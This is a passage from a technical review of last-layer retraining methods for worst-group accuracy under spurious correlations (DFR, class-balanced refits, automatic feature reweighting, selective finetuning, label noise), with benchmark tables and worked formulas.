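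If the core and spurious features are independent given the class, as in the two-feature example, a refit with plenty of data lowers the correct class's lead by the logarithm of these odds. Balancing the classes sets the first factor to 1 but leaves the second unchanged, whereas balancing the groups sets both to 1. The table applies the formula to the validation counts for one group per benchmark, chosen from those ERM often misclassifies.

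| Benchmark | Group | Odds against the right class | Factor from class sizes | Factor from the spurious feature |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | blond men | 45.5 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| CivilComments | toxic, identity mentioned | 5.1 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| MultiNLI | entailment with negation (against contradiction) | 7.6 | 1.0 | 7.6 |

The backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set are already balanced, so balancing the classes also balances the groups, and the class-balanced refit is almost the same procedure as DFR. On CivilComments, toxic comments are at a disadvantage because they are rare, not because of the identities they mention, so class balancing removes that disadvantage.

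CelebA has both problems. Non-blond men outnumber blond men 45 to 1, and class balancing reduces this ratio to about 8 to 1. Blond men still make up only 3% of the class-balanced data, compared with 25% in DFR. The three classes in MultiNLI are equally common from the start, so class balancing has nothing to correct.

The class-balanced refit lowers average accuracy where the classes are very unequal. On CivilComments, average accuracy fell from 92.0% with ERM to 87.1% after the refit, about the same as with DFR. On CelebA, it fell by less than a percentage point.

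Whether the base model was trained on balanced classes matters little. When LaBonte and colleagues started from base models trained without class balancing, the class-balanced refit reached a WGA of 92.3% on Waterbirds, 71.1% on CelebA, 78.4% on CivilComments and 64.7% on MultiNLI, all within three points of the results above. Refitting the last layer can therefore correct for class imbalance without retraining the whole network. Refitting it on data in natural proportions can also undo the base model's class balancing. On CelebA, this lowered WGA from 66.3% to 41.9%.

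### The "free lunch"

The refits above used extra data from the validation set. LaBonte and colleagues asked whether someone with only a training set should use all of it for ERM or hold some out to refit the last layer. They trained a network by class-balanced ERM on a random 95% of the data and refitted its last layer on the other 5%, also with balanced classes. They ran this comparison on the training set and on a larger pool that also included half of the validation set.

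| Data | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training set | ERM on all of it | 72.6 | 66.3 | 60.2 | 67.4 |
| | ERM on 95%, refit on 5% | 72.4 | 74.1 | 80.7 | 64.4 |
| Larger pool | ERM on all of it | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| | ERM on 95%, refit on 5% | 83.1 | 71.3 | 80.8 | 65.6 |

They called this a "free lunch" because it raised WGA without additional data or labels. They put the largest gain at 17 points, but their detailed results show 20.5 points on CivilComments. The lower figure probably comes from another of their tables, which compares the same 60.2% with 77.9%. They also count Waterbirds among the benchmarks that improved, but in the table above its WGA did not rise on the training set, and the 1.2-point rise on the larger pool is less than the standard deviation between runs. A gain on Waterbirds would have been surprising,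 because 5% of its training set is 240 images, only about three of which show a waterbird on land.

The gains on CelebA and CivilComments were hard to explain. A random 5% of the data has the same group proportions as the other 95%, so the new layer should learn the same rule as the old one, as in the two-feature example. The base model also trained on slightly less data, which should have made the result worse, if anything. *Saving a Split for Last-Layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, a poster by LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar on an early version of the work, calls the improvement "surprising and unexplained".

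On MultiNLI, the split lowered WGA by three points or more. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that ERM had too little data there, so holding some back hurt more than the refit helped. They note that adding half of the validation set raised ERM's WGA from 67.4% to 69.2%, but that rise is smaller than the standard deviation of the 67.4% figure. In their earlier experiment, the base model had the whole training set and the refit used separate data, yet WGA still fell from 67.4% to 64.7%. This also counts against their explanation. Most of the harm on MultiNLI therefore seems to come from the refit, not from the missing 5%.

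### A first explanation: collapsed embeddings and wide margins

In December 2025, Hill and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2023 paper, tried to explain the free lunch. Their first hypothesis combined two known tendencies of neural networks.

One tendency is neural collapse. When a network trains for a very long time, the embeddings of all the training examples in a class can shrink towards their mean. Majority groups contribute most of the examples, so they largely determine where that mean lies. A last layer fitted to these collapsed embeddings would suit the majority and might misclassify new minority examples, whose embeddings do not collapse. The other tendency is that gradient descent moves a linear classifier towards the maximum-margin solution. Earlier theoretical work had shown that, under certain conditions, this solution approaches the best possible WGA as the amount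 of data grows. Hill and colleagues therefore supposed that refitting on held-out data, where the embeddings had not collapsed, would give a fairer boundary even if the groups were unequal.

To test the first part, they measured how widely the embeddings spread within classes, relative to the distance between classes:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

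Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the embeddings around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means themselves, $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes. Complete collapse gives a value of zero. An exact calculation would have needed 150 gigabytes of memory for ResNet-50, so they estimated the value. For a random vector $z$ whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected value of $z^\top M z$ equals the trace of $M$. Averaging $z^\top M z$ over a few such vectors estimates the trace using only a few megabytes, because the matrices don't have to be stored.

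The measure fell during the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly constant on all four benchmarks. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

This is good evidence against complete collapse, but a factor of ten doesn't rule out smaller differences between training and held-out embeddings, such as those that Kirichenko and colleagues saw in the minority groups of Waterbirds. Hill and colleagues also seem to have measured the network's output before it averages over positions in the image, rather than the input to the last layer. Their vectors for ResNet-50 have 100,352 numbers, which matches the size of the output before averaging and is 49 times the 2,048 in the network's embedding. They could therefore have missed collapse that appears only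 after averaging.

The results did not support the second part of the hypothesis either. If wide margins made the refit robust, groups with a larger minimum margin on the held-out data should have had higher test accuracy. The correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.53 and were close to zero on CivilComments, where the free-lunch gain was largest. Hill and colleagues computed them across three runs, so the individual values are imprecise.

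Slow convergence is stronger evidence. The new layer had not reached the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. This is expected from theory, because the bound on the remaining distance after $t$ steps shrinks only in proportion to $\log\log t/\log t$. Going from 10,000 steps to 100,000 reduces the bound by about 12%. A property that takes so long to appear is unlikely to explain what happens in an ordinary refit.

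### Group balance as the explanation

In the experiment with different group ratios described in the previous section, Hill and colleagues found that retraining clearly helped only when the groups were better balanced in the held-out set than in the training set. They kept the classes equal throughout, so the differences in results came from the balance of groups within each class.

The support for this explanation varies between benchmarks. For each ratio in the held-out set, Hill and colleagues report the correlation between the WGA of the refitted models and that of the ERM models. All five correlations were above 0.99 on CivilComments, and they ranged from 0.90 to 0.96 on Waterbirds and from 0.74 to 0.87 on MultiNLI. On CelebA, four were between 0.79 and 0.93, but the fifth was only 0.35. With only five ratios to compare, one noisy result can change a correlation considerably. Hill and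 colleagues repeated the experiment on the two image benchmarks with a Swin Transformer, which has a different architecture from ResNet-50, and again found that retraining tended to help only when it improved the balance.

They also compared ERM with last-layer retraining without balancing the data in either stage. As before, the ERM models also trained on the held-out examples. For Waterbirds, these came from the training set rather than the more balanced validation set. On all four benchmarks, retraining either lowered WGA or changed it by less than one standard deviation. Holding out data for retraining therefore gives no advantage by itself, so the gains on CelebA and CivilComments must have come from class balancing.

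But LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes in both stages. If class balancing was responsible, it must have worked much better in the last layer than in the full network.

### Three ways to balance the classes

Subsampling, resampling and weighting, described earlier as ways to balance groups, can also balance classes. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, call them subsetting, upsampling and upweighting. They compared the three when training whole networks on the benchmarks with unequal classes. The larger class outnumbers the smaller by 3.3 to 1 in Waterbirds, 5.7 to 1 in CelebA and nearly 8 to 1 in CivilComments.

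**Resampling and weighting** both failed on CelebA and CivilComments. WGA fell sharply as training went on, until it was no better than without class balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the minority group of the rarer class. On CelebA, each of the 1,387 blond men counts 5.7 times as much as each non-blond person, and a large network can memorise them all. Stopping early seems to prevent most of the fall, but finding the best moment to stop usually takes group labels. LaBonte and colleagues also trained for longer than usual, with about three times the normal number of steps on CelebA, which probably made the fall steeper.

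**Subsampling** helped on CelebA but hurt on Waterbirds, and the difference depends on whether the larger class contains a small group. On CelebA, the people who are not blond divide almost evenly between men and women, so discarding most of them leaves plenty of each. All the blond men remain, and their share of the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, the larger class contains a small group, the 184 landbirds on water. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 landbirds on water, and WGA falls.

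LaBonte and colleagues also tried a mixture, which discards some of the larger class and then resamples to balance the rest. On Waterbirds, reducing the landbirds to twice the number of waterbirds before resampling gave a WGA of 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for resampling alone. On CivilComments, the best ratio was 3 to 1, which gave 77.6%. Zhang (2025) writes in *Group Robustness under the Microscope* that the mixture "consistently improves" WGA, but on CelebA subsampling alone was the best method, at 74.1%. Choosing the ratio doesn't require group labels. LaBonte and colleagues picked the same method on all three benchmarks whether they used worst-class or worst-group accuracy to choose.

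The balancing method also affected whether larger networks had higher WGA. In the 2024 experiments, on networks with about 3 million to 100 million weights, WGA generally rose with size if the method suited the dataset. With unbalanced classes or an unsuitable method, WGA stayed level or fell, although average accuracy kept rising.

The choice between resampling and subsampling hardly matters when only the last layer is retrained. In the class-balanced refit of 2023, switching between them changed WGA by less than one point on every benchmark. Hill and colleagues explain that the refit avoids the instability of training the whole network because it only fits a linear layer to fixed embeddings.

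The choice of balancing method can matter more for groups than for classes, because the rarest groups are much smaller than the rarest classes. When Hill and colleagues balanced the groups on CelebA, refits with subsampling consistently beat refits with resampling or weighting. They used no penalty on the model's weights, whereas LaBonte and colleagues used one in 2023 and found only a small difference between the methods. This supports the earlier suggestion that resampling needs a penalty to work well.

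### Where the free lunch came from

In the free-lunch experiment, LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes by resampling in both stages. On CelebA and CivilComments, this weakened the ERM baseline but not the refit. Hill and colleagues conclude that most of the refit's apparent gain came from comparing it with this weakened baseline.

The 2023 results already contained signs of this. On CivilComments, class-balanced ERM had a WGA of 60.2%, lower than the 63.8% without class balancing, although the difference is within the variation between runs. LaBonte and colleagues also list results from earlier work for class-balanced ERM with resampling and early stopping, which reached 78.9% on CivilComments and 76.8% on CelebA. Compared with that stronger baseline, the split training set was about two points better on CivilComments (80.7%) and almost three points worse on CelebA (74.1%), where the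 baseline has a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

On Waterbirds, refitting the last layer on a separate held-out set raised WGA from 81.9% to 92.6% because that set was half of the validation set, which has balanced backgrounds. When the refit data came from the skewed training set instead, WGA hardly changed.

This explains most of what was puzzling, but splitting the data can still be useful. The earlier results with early stopping used group labels to choose the settings, whereas the split needed neither group labels nor tuning. Hill and colleagues found that refitting the last layer with balanced classes can also make up for poor class balancing in the base model. On CelebA, ERM with weighted classes did very poorly, but this refit brought its WGA to within one standard deviation of the best ERM model's. In practice, balancing the classes in the last layer is easier than finding a method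 that works for the whole network.

The same reasoning applies to automatic feature reweighting and selective last-layer finetuning, which try to give minority examples more influence without group labels. Hill and colleagues argue that such methods work by making the held-out data effectively more balanced. They expect DFR to be close to an upper limit for refits that don't use group labels.

### What balance does not explain

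In three cases, retraining still beat every ERM model by at least one standard deviation. On CelebA, the base model used subsampling and the refit used weighting. On CivilComments, one case used resampling for the base model and subsampling for the refit, and the other used weighting and then resampling. Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular examples in the held-out set may matter as well as their balance. Chance could also explain these results, because they tried 16 combinations on each of four benchmarks with three runs each, and one standard deviation is a low threshold for 64 comparisons.

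The MultiNLI results are harder to explain, because ERM did better there than every version of class-balanced or unbalanced retraining that Hill and colleagues tried. If only balance mattered, retraining with the original class proportions should have matched ERM. Fitting a new layer from scratch on less data may lose some of what the original layer had learned, but none of these experiments tests that directly.

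Groups within a class may also differ in ways that class balancing cannot correct. LaBonte and colleagues (2024) measured how much each group's embeddings varied along their direction of greatest spread after training with balanced classes. Within each class, the minority group varied at least as much as the majority group, except in one run on CelebA. The class with the largest difference usually also had the largest gap in accuracy. A group with more spread-out embeddings tends to have more examples on the wrong side of a boundary, so the finding could help explain why minority groups remain harder to classify. However, small samples tend to exaggerate the greatest spread, and some of these groups are very small, such as the 56 waterbirds on land. Repeating the measurement with the same number of examples from each group would show how much of the difference is real.

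## Can minority examples be found without group labels?

Balancing the classes does not remove a spurious correlation within a class, which is why the class-balanced refit scores 13 points below DFR on CelebA. Several methods try to close this gap by using the base model's errors to guess which held-out examples belong to minority groups, then giving those examples more influence on the new layer. The errors help identify minority examples because a model that relies on a spurious feature errs mostly where that feature points to the wrong class.

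In the two-feature example, the rule trained on the original data, $2c+2.94a$, misclassifies 68.2% of minority examples and 0.7% of majority examples. The minority makes up 5% of the data, so its share of all mistakes is

$$\frac{0.05\times 68.2}{0.05\times 68.2+0.95\times 0.7}\approx 84\%$$

A fully trained network classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, so it makes too few mistakes on them to identify minority examples. Just Train Twice stops its first model early, while it still misclassifies some training examples. Last-layer retraining can instead use the ordinary base model's mistakes on held-out data.

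Refitting on the mistakes alone would not work, however. In a two-class task, reversing the sign of every weight in the original last layer corrects all of its mistakes but misclassifies every other example. The methods below therefore keep the correctly classified examples at a lower weight, keep the new layer close to the original, or do both.

### Automatic feature reweighting

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, give every held-out example a weight that depends on how badly the base model does on it. (Their first author is not the Qiu of *Complexity Matters*.) They train the base model by ERM on 80% of the training set and refit the last layer on the other 20%, which has the same skewed groups. The weight of example $i$ is

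$$\mu_i\;\propto\;\frac{e^{-\gamma p_i}}{n_{y_i}}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the base model gives to the correct class, $n_{y_i}$ is the number of examples of that class in the reweighting set, and $\gamma\ge 0$ controls how much the poorly predicted examples count.

With $\gamma=4$, if the base model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, the exponential is $e^{-3.8}\approx 0.022$. If it gives 0.10, the exponential is $e^{-0.4}\approx 0.670$. When both examples belong to the same class, the poorly predicted one counts $e^{3.4}\approx 30$ times as much as the other. The ratio would be about 2.3 at $\gamma=1$ and about 900 at $\gamma=8$.

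On Waterbirds, these weights come close to balancing the groups. At $\gamma=4.4$, landbirds on land received 23% of the total weight, landbirds on water 15%, and the two groups of waterbirds 31% each. But the reweighting set, which is 20% of the training set, contains only about 11 waterbirds on land, so those few images carried almost a third of the weight. With these group weights, the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i\mu_i^2$, can be at most about 100, although the set has 959 images.

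A penalty limits how far the new layer can follow so few examples. With $\hat W$ for the original last-layer weights and $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$, the refit minimises

$$\min_W\;\sum_i \mu_i\,\ell_i(W)\;+\;\lambda\,\lVert W-\hat W\rVert_2^2$$

This penalty pulls the weights towards their original values, rather than towards zero as DFR's does. It also protects the majority groups, because the original layer already classifies them well. Removing the penalty lowered WGA by only 0.3 points on Waterbirds and 0.7 on CelebA, which are image datasets, but by 2.3 on MultiNLI.

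The table shows WGA in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets. CivilComments has 16 groups here. The fifth dataset contains chest X-rays from two sources, and the source of an image is the spurious feature for pneumonia.

| Benchmark | ERM | Automatic feature reweighting | DFR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 (97.3) | 90.4 (94.2) | 92.9 (94.2) |
| CelebA | 47.2 (95.6) | 82.0 (91.3) | 88.3 (91.3) |
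| MultiNLI | 67.9 (82.4) | 73.4 (81.4) | 74.7 (82.1) |
| CivilComments | 57.4 (92.6) | 68.7 (89.8) | 70.1 (87.2) |
| Chest X-rays | 4.4 (95.3) | 56.0 (70.1) | 59.8 (64.2) |

Automatic feature reweighting came within four points of DFR on every dataset except CelebA, and it beat Just Train Twice on every dataset except CivilComments. On average, it added 6% to the time ERM takes, including the time to compute the embeddings. Just Train Twice added 205%, because its first model converges slowly and its second trains on many repeated examples. Correct-n-Contrast added 550%.

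When $\gamma=0$, the exponential equals one for every example, so the weights depend only on class size and the method becomes a class-balanced refit, as Hill and colleagues observe. Qiu and colleagues found that this setting alone raised WGA on Waterbirds considerably, because the smallest group belongs to the rarer class. Some of the method's gain over ERM therefore does not come from finding minority examples. The exponential weights seem to add more on CelebA, where the class-balanced refits described earlier reached 71% to 74% and automatic feature reweighting reached 82.0%. That comparison somewhat favors automatic feature reweighting, because the class-balanced refits were not tuned.

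### Why the weights fail to balance CelebA

On CelebA, no value of $\gamma$ came close to balancing the groups. The base model does worst on blond men, but it also misclassifies many blond women, who outnumber blond men 16 to 1 in the training set. With $\gamma=0$, blond men received too little weight. With $\gamma=4$, accuracy rose for both blond groups but fell for the other two. Qiu and colleagues reached about 86% by refitting on the same examples with weights balanced using the true group labels.

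To test whether a better formula would help, they trained a small neural network to turn the base model's predictions and the class label into weights that balance the groups as evenly as possible. It could not balance CelebA either, and the function it learned looked much like the exponential. The base model's predictions apparently lack the information needed to separate blond men from hard-to-classify blond women, so other methods that weight examples by these predictions should have the same limit.

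Correct-n-Contrast, which retrains the whole network, reached 88.8% on CelebA. *SAGE* gets around the limit another way, by generating a balanced set for the refit instead of searching the existing data for minority examples.

The weights do little harm when the data has no known spurious feature. On CIFAR-10, worst-class accuracy was 89.6% with ERM and 89.3% after the refit.

### Selective last-layer finetuning

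Instead of weighting every held-out example, one can choose a few and discard the rest. LaBonte and colleagues do this in selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which they proposed in the same 2023 paper as the class-balanced refit. They choose 20, 100 or 500 examples from half of the validation set and adjust the last layer on those alone, drawing equally often from each class. They tried four ways of choosing:

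- **Misclassification:** the examples with the highest loss under the base model.
- **Early-stop misclassification:** the examples with the highest loss under a copy of the network saved 10%, 20% or 50% of the way through training.
- **Dropout disagreement:** the examples whose predictions change most when a random 50% to 90% of the last layer's inputs are set to zero.
- **Early-stop disagreement:** the examples on which the finished network and the early copy differ most.

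SELF finetunes the original last layer instead of training a new one, which would overfit such a small set. Finetuning runs for 250 steps on images or 500 on text.

Disagreement can be measured on unlabelled examples, so an annotator only has to supply class labels for the chosen ones. LaBonte and colleagues report that this requires less than 3% of the held-out class labels. That figure can only be a total over the four benchmarks, because half of the Waterbirds validation set is 600 images, of which even 20 are 3.3% and 500 are 83%.

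The table gives WGA in per cent, averaged over three runs. CivilComments has four groups here.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Class-balanced refit on all held-out data | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| SELF, random choice | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| SELF, misclassification | 92.6 | 83.0 | 62.7 | 72.2 |
| SELF, early-stop misclassification | 92.2 | 80.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
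| SELF, dropout disagreement | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.9 | 68.7 |
| SELF, early-stop disagreement | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| DFR | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Early-stop disagreement is the only variant that does well on all four benchmarks, and it stays within about three points of DFR. But its selection of examples probably doesn't explain all of this performance. On CelebA, it beats the class-balanced refit by 10.2 points, and finetuning on randomly chosen examples already gains 6.5 of them. The random variant's results had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs, so the exact share due to selection is uncertain. The gain from random choice probably comes from staying close to the original layer and from choosing the settings by validation WGA, which LaBonte and colleagues did for every SELF variant. On MultiNLI, by contrast, random choice gained almost nothing and selection gained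 four to eight points.

The chosen sets can also contain few minority examples. In the half of the CelebA validation set that SELF draws from, 1% of the people are blond men. Selecting examples by early-stop disagreement raised this share to 2%, while selecting by misclassification raised it to 25%, the share in a balanced set. Yet the two variants had almost the same WGA. This does not fit well with Hill and colleagues' view that such methods work by making the held-out data more balanced. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the choice of examples also matters, and that examples the model is unsure about may be more useful for retraining the last layer than those it gets badly wrong.

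### Why misclassification fails on CivilComments

On CivilComments, choosing examples by misclassification gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.7%, almost 18 points below choosing them at random. A shortage of minority examples cannot explain this, because toxic comments that mention an identity made up 51% of the chosen set, twice their share in a group-balanced set.

For the early-stop variant, LaBonte and colleagues point out that worst-group accuracy on CivilComments falls during ERM training. The early-stopped model therefore relies on the spurious feature less than the finished network does, so its mistakes are a poor guide to the finished network's weaknesses. Selecting examples on which the two models disagree works whichever model is more biased.

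LaBonte and colleagues also suggest that the misclassified comments are too hard. After finetuning, the last layer got only 0.4% of them right, compared with 58.1% of the examples chosen by early-stop disagreement. They conclude that no last layer could fit these comments without a change to the features. This cannot be literally true in a task with two classes, because the original layer with its signs reversed would classify all of them correctly. More likely, tuning rejected any run that came close to fitting them, since such a layer would fail on most other comments. A poor fit to the chosen set also does not by itself make finetuning fail. On MultiNLI, the finetuned layer got 0.2% of the misclassified examples right and still reached a WGA of 72.2%.

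Wrong class labels may also contribute. If annotators mislabelled some comments, a good classifier will appear to misclassify them with high confidence, so they will be among the first examples the method selects.

### A proof that disagreement favours minority examples

LaBonte and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that two networks disagree more on minority examples. Suppose that the embedding contains a core feature and a spurious feature. Let $u$ and $v$ be their values for one example, with the sign chosen so that a positive value favours the correct class. Then $u$ is always positive, while $v$ is positive in the majority and negative in the minority. The finished network and its early copy have the same features but weight them differently:

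$$s=\alpha u+\beta v,\qquad s'=\alpha' u+\beta' v$$

The proof assumes that the two weights have the same sum in both networks, $\alpha+\beta=\alpha'+\beta'$. If one network puts $\delta$ more weight on the spurious feature, it must put $\delta$ less on the core feature, and the scores differ by

$$|s-s'|=|\delta|\,|u-v|$$

The difference is $|\delta|$ for a majority example with $u=2$ and $v=1$, and $3|\delta|$ for a minority example with $u=2$ and $v=-1$. The sign of $\delta$ has no effect, so it does not matter which network relies more on the spurious feature.

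The result depends heavily on the assumption about the sum. If longer training raised both weights by $\delta$ instead, the difference would be $|\delta|\,|u+v|$, which is $3|\delta|$ for the majority example and $|\delta|$ for the minority one. Weights often grow during training, because larger weights lower the logistic loss on examples the network already classifies correctly. LaBonte and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that early stopping hardly changes accuracy on ordinary test data, but this is weak support for an exact equality.

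The proof also measures disagreement as the difference between the two networks' probabilities, but the experiments above used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows faster when one network is very confident. When LaBonte and colleagues used the proof's measure instead, WGA fell from 83.9% to 72.9% on CelebA and from 70.7% to 66.3% on MultiNLI.

### Wrong group labels

Guessing which examples belong to minority groups may be worthwhile even when group labels are available, because some of those labels may be wrong. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (also titled *For Robust Worst-Group Accuracy, Ignore Group Annotations*), Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) studied how retraining the last layer on group-balanced data is affected when annotators sometimes record the wrong value of the spurious feature. They cite evidence that as many as 40% of human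 class labels for images can be wrong, and expect labels of spurious features to be about as unreliable.

A small error rate does a lot of damage when the minority is small. Suppose that the minority makes up 5% of each class and that 5% of the group labels are wrong. The few mislabelled members of the large majority are then as numerous as the correctly labelled members of the minority, so only half of the examples labelled "minority" belong there. In general, if the minority has a share $m$ of each class and each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, its true share after balancing is

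$$\frac12\cdot\frac{(1-\eta)\,m}{(1-\eta)\,m+\eta\,(1-m)}\;+\;\frac12\cdot\frac{\eta\, m}{\eta\, m+(1-\eta)(1-m)}$$

which is the formula of Stromberg and colleagues in slightly different notation. The table applies it to the two-feature example, where $m$ is 5%. The last column uses the earlier formula for minority accuracy at a given minority share.

| Wrong group labels | True minority share after balancing | Minority accuracy after the refit |
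|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 50% | 84.1% |
| 1% | 42% | 79.9% |
| 5% | 25% | 67.5% |
| 10% | 16% | 57.3% |
| 20% | 9% | 44.6% |
| 50% | 5% | 31.8% |

When 10% of the labels are wrong, more than half of the benefit of balancing is lost. At 50%, the labels are pure noise, and the refit gives the same rule as ordinary training. Under simplifying assumptions that include unlimited data and groups of the same shape, Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy declines in this way and that weighting the groups is no better than subsampling them.

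Their experiments on the benchmarks mostly agree. When they flipped some of the group labels in the half of the validation set used for the refit, WGA dropped clearly on CelebA and MultiNLI, but hardly at all on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set are already balanced, so $m$ is 50% and the formula gives 50% for any error rate. The spurious feature in CivilComments is also fairly balanced.

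To find the minority without group labels, they fit a linear classifier to the skewed held-out embeddings, with an L1 penalty strong enough to leave it only a few features. DFR uses an L1 penalty on balanced data to keep the core features, but a stronger penalty on skewed data should keep the spurious ones, because those features predict the class so well there. They presume that the examples this classifier gets wrong are the minority, and train a second classifier on all the held-out data with extra weight on those examples.

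With clean group labels, this method is only slightly less accurate than a balanced refit. On CelebA it beat the group-balanced refits once 10% of their group labels were wrong. On MultiNLI it matched them at 5% and beat them at 10%. Its WGA was 92.5% on Waterbirds, 83.5% on CelebA and 81.6% on CivilComments. The L1 penalty in the crude classifier is essential on real data. Replacing it with an L2 penalty lowered WGA to 68.4% on CelebA and 51.2% on CivilComments.

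By contrast, misclassification SELF, which uses the original last layer's mistakes, does badly on CivilComments. Stromberg and colleagues attribute this to class balancing, which in their version of SELF discards most of an already very uneven set of mistakes. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes by resampling, which discards nothing, so this explanation can explain only the failure in Stromberg and colleagues' own runs.

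### Wrong class labels

Methods that don't use group labels are still vulnerable to wrong class labels, especially if they look for the base model's mistakes. If an annotator labels an ordinary landbird on land as a waterbird, a good classifier will predict "landbird", and the apparent mistake will make the image look like a minority example. Waterbirds contains errors of this kind, such as Western Meadowlarks labelled "waterbird".

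The two-feature example gives an idea of the scale. With correct labels, 84% of the base model's mistakes were minority examples. Now suppose that 5% of the held-out class labels are wrong. The base model predicts the true class for 96% of those examples, so almost all of them count as mistakes, and they outnumber the real ones:

$$\underbrace{0.05\times 96.0\%}_{\text{wrong labels}}=4.8\%\qquad\text{against}\qquad \underbrace{0.95\times 4.0\%}_{\text{real mistakes}}=3.8\%$$

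Correctly labelled minority examples now make up only 37% of the apparent mistakes. With 20% wrong labels, they make up 12%.

Choosing the examples with the highest loss makes label noise more harmful, because the base model is usually most confident about ordinary majority examples and so has a high loss on those that are mislabelled. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) point this out for SELF in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*. Automatic feature reweighting should have the same problem, since a mislabelled majority example has a $p$ near zero and receives nearly the maximum weight.

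Making the base model more robust to wrong labels does not solve the problem, because a robust model still predicts the true class of a mislabelled example, and that prediction counts as a mistake. Stromberg and colleagues describe an earlier method by Oh and colleagues that chooses examples by how uncertain the prediction is instead of whether it matches the label. This method withstands heavy label noise, but it is less accurate when the labels are clean and requires retraining the whole network.

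Stromberg and colleagues instead correct the labels before searching for minority examples. They replace each held-out label with the majority vote among the $k$ examples with the most similar embeddings. Suppose that all 15 nearest neighbours of an example truly belong to its class and that each label is wrong with probability 20%, independently of the others. The vote is wrong only if at least eight of the 15 labels are wrong, which has a probability of 0.4%, so one round of voting would remove almost all the errors. Noisier labels require more neighbours. Stromberg and colleagues then run SELF or the method with the crude classifier on the cleaned labels, and they report that the combination gives the best available WGA over a wide range of noise levels.

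Voting depends on an example's neighbours belonging to its class, which is least likely for the minority examples that the base model misclassifies. A waterbird on land that the base model classifies as a landbird may lie among landbirds in the embedding, and the vote could then replace its correct label with a wrong one. The experiments also use a base model trained on clean labels and a clean set for tuning, so only the labels for the refit are noisy. Stromberg and colleagues cite evidence that label noise does fairly little damage to embeddings, so the use of clean labels to train the base model is less of a concern.

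### Group labels used for tuning

These methods all fit the last layer without group labels, but they choose their settings by WGA on a validation set, and measuring WGA requires group labels. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues argue in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* that supposedly label-free methods generally still depend on group information to reach their best results.

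| Method | What the group labels determine | Group-labelled examples on CelebA |
|---|---|---:|
| Class-balanced refit | nothing | 0 |
| SELF | number of examples chosen, learning rate, early copy or dropout rate | about 9,900 |
| Refit with a crude classifier | strength of both penalties, extra weight on the presumed minority | about 9,900 |
| Automatic feature reweighting | $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and when to stop | 19,867 |
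| DFR | the new layer and the strength of its penalty | 19,867 |

When both methods use group labels for the full validation set, automatic feature reweighting scores lower than DFR. Its advantage is that it needs far fewer labels. Qiu and colleagues found that on Waterbirds it achieved nearly its full gain when tuned on 0.5% of the validation set, or about five images. DFR fitted to the same images did worse than ERM. With small fractions of the labels, automatic feature reweighting was clearly ahead on three of the four benchmarks, though DFR overtook it on CelebA as the number of labels grew.

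Five images are too few to measure accuracy on four groups, so the method probably succeeded because almost any of the available settings would have worked. Qiu and colleagues searched values of $\gamma$ from 4 to 20 on Waterbirds, from 1 to 3 on CelebA, and from 100 to 100,000 on MultiNLI. At $\gamma=100$, an example with $p=0$ counts 22,000 times as much as one with $p=0.1$, so the refit on MultiNLI learns almost entirely from the examples the base model gets most wrong. The three ranges do not overlap, and someone with a new dataset and no group labels would not know which to use.

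Qiu and colleagues also ran the method with no tuning at all, using 100 training steps and no penalty.

| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 |
| $\gamma=1$ | 72.3 | 75.9 |
| $\gamma=2$ | 76.2 | 81.1 |
| $\gamma=4$ | 84.4 | 72.1 |
| $\gamma=8$ | 84.1 | 61.0 |

Seven of the eight results beat ERM, so an untuned refit is usually better than none. But the best $\gamma$ for CelebA scores eight points below the best result on Waterbirds, and the best $\gamma$ for Waterbirds scores nine points below the best result on CelebA. Qiu and colleagues describe the method as robust to $\gamma$ because WGA stayed high over a wide range of values in other experiments. In those experiments, they appear to have stopped training at the step with the highest validation WGA, which requires group labels to compute.

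Other methods lose even more without group labels for tuning, as Liu and colleagues found with Just Train Twice on Waterbirds. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) cites a 2021 finding that WGA drops by 10% to 25% when training is stopped based on average validation accuracy. In *Boosting worst-group accuracy without group annotations*, Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang propose a method that uses no group labels for training or validation, and report that it matches the WGA of methods that use them.

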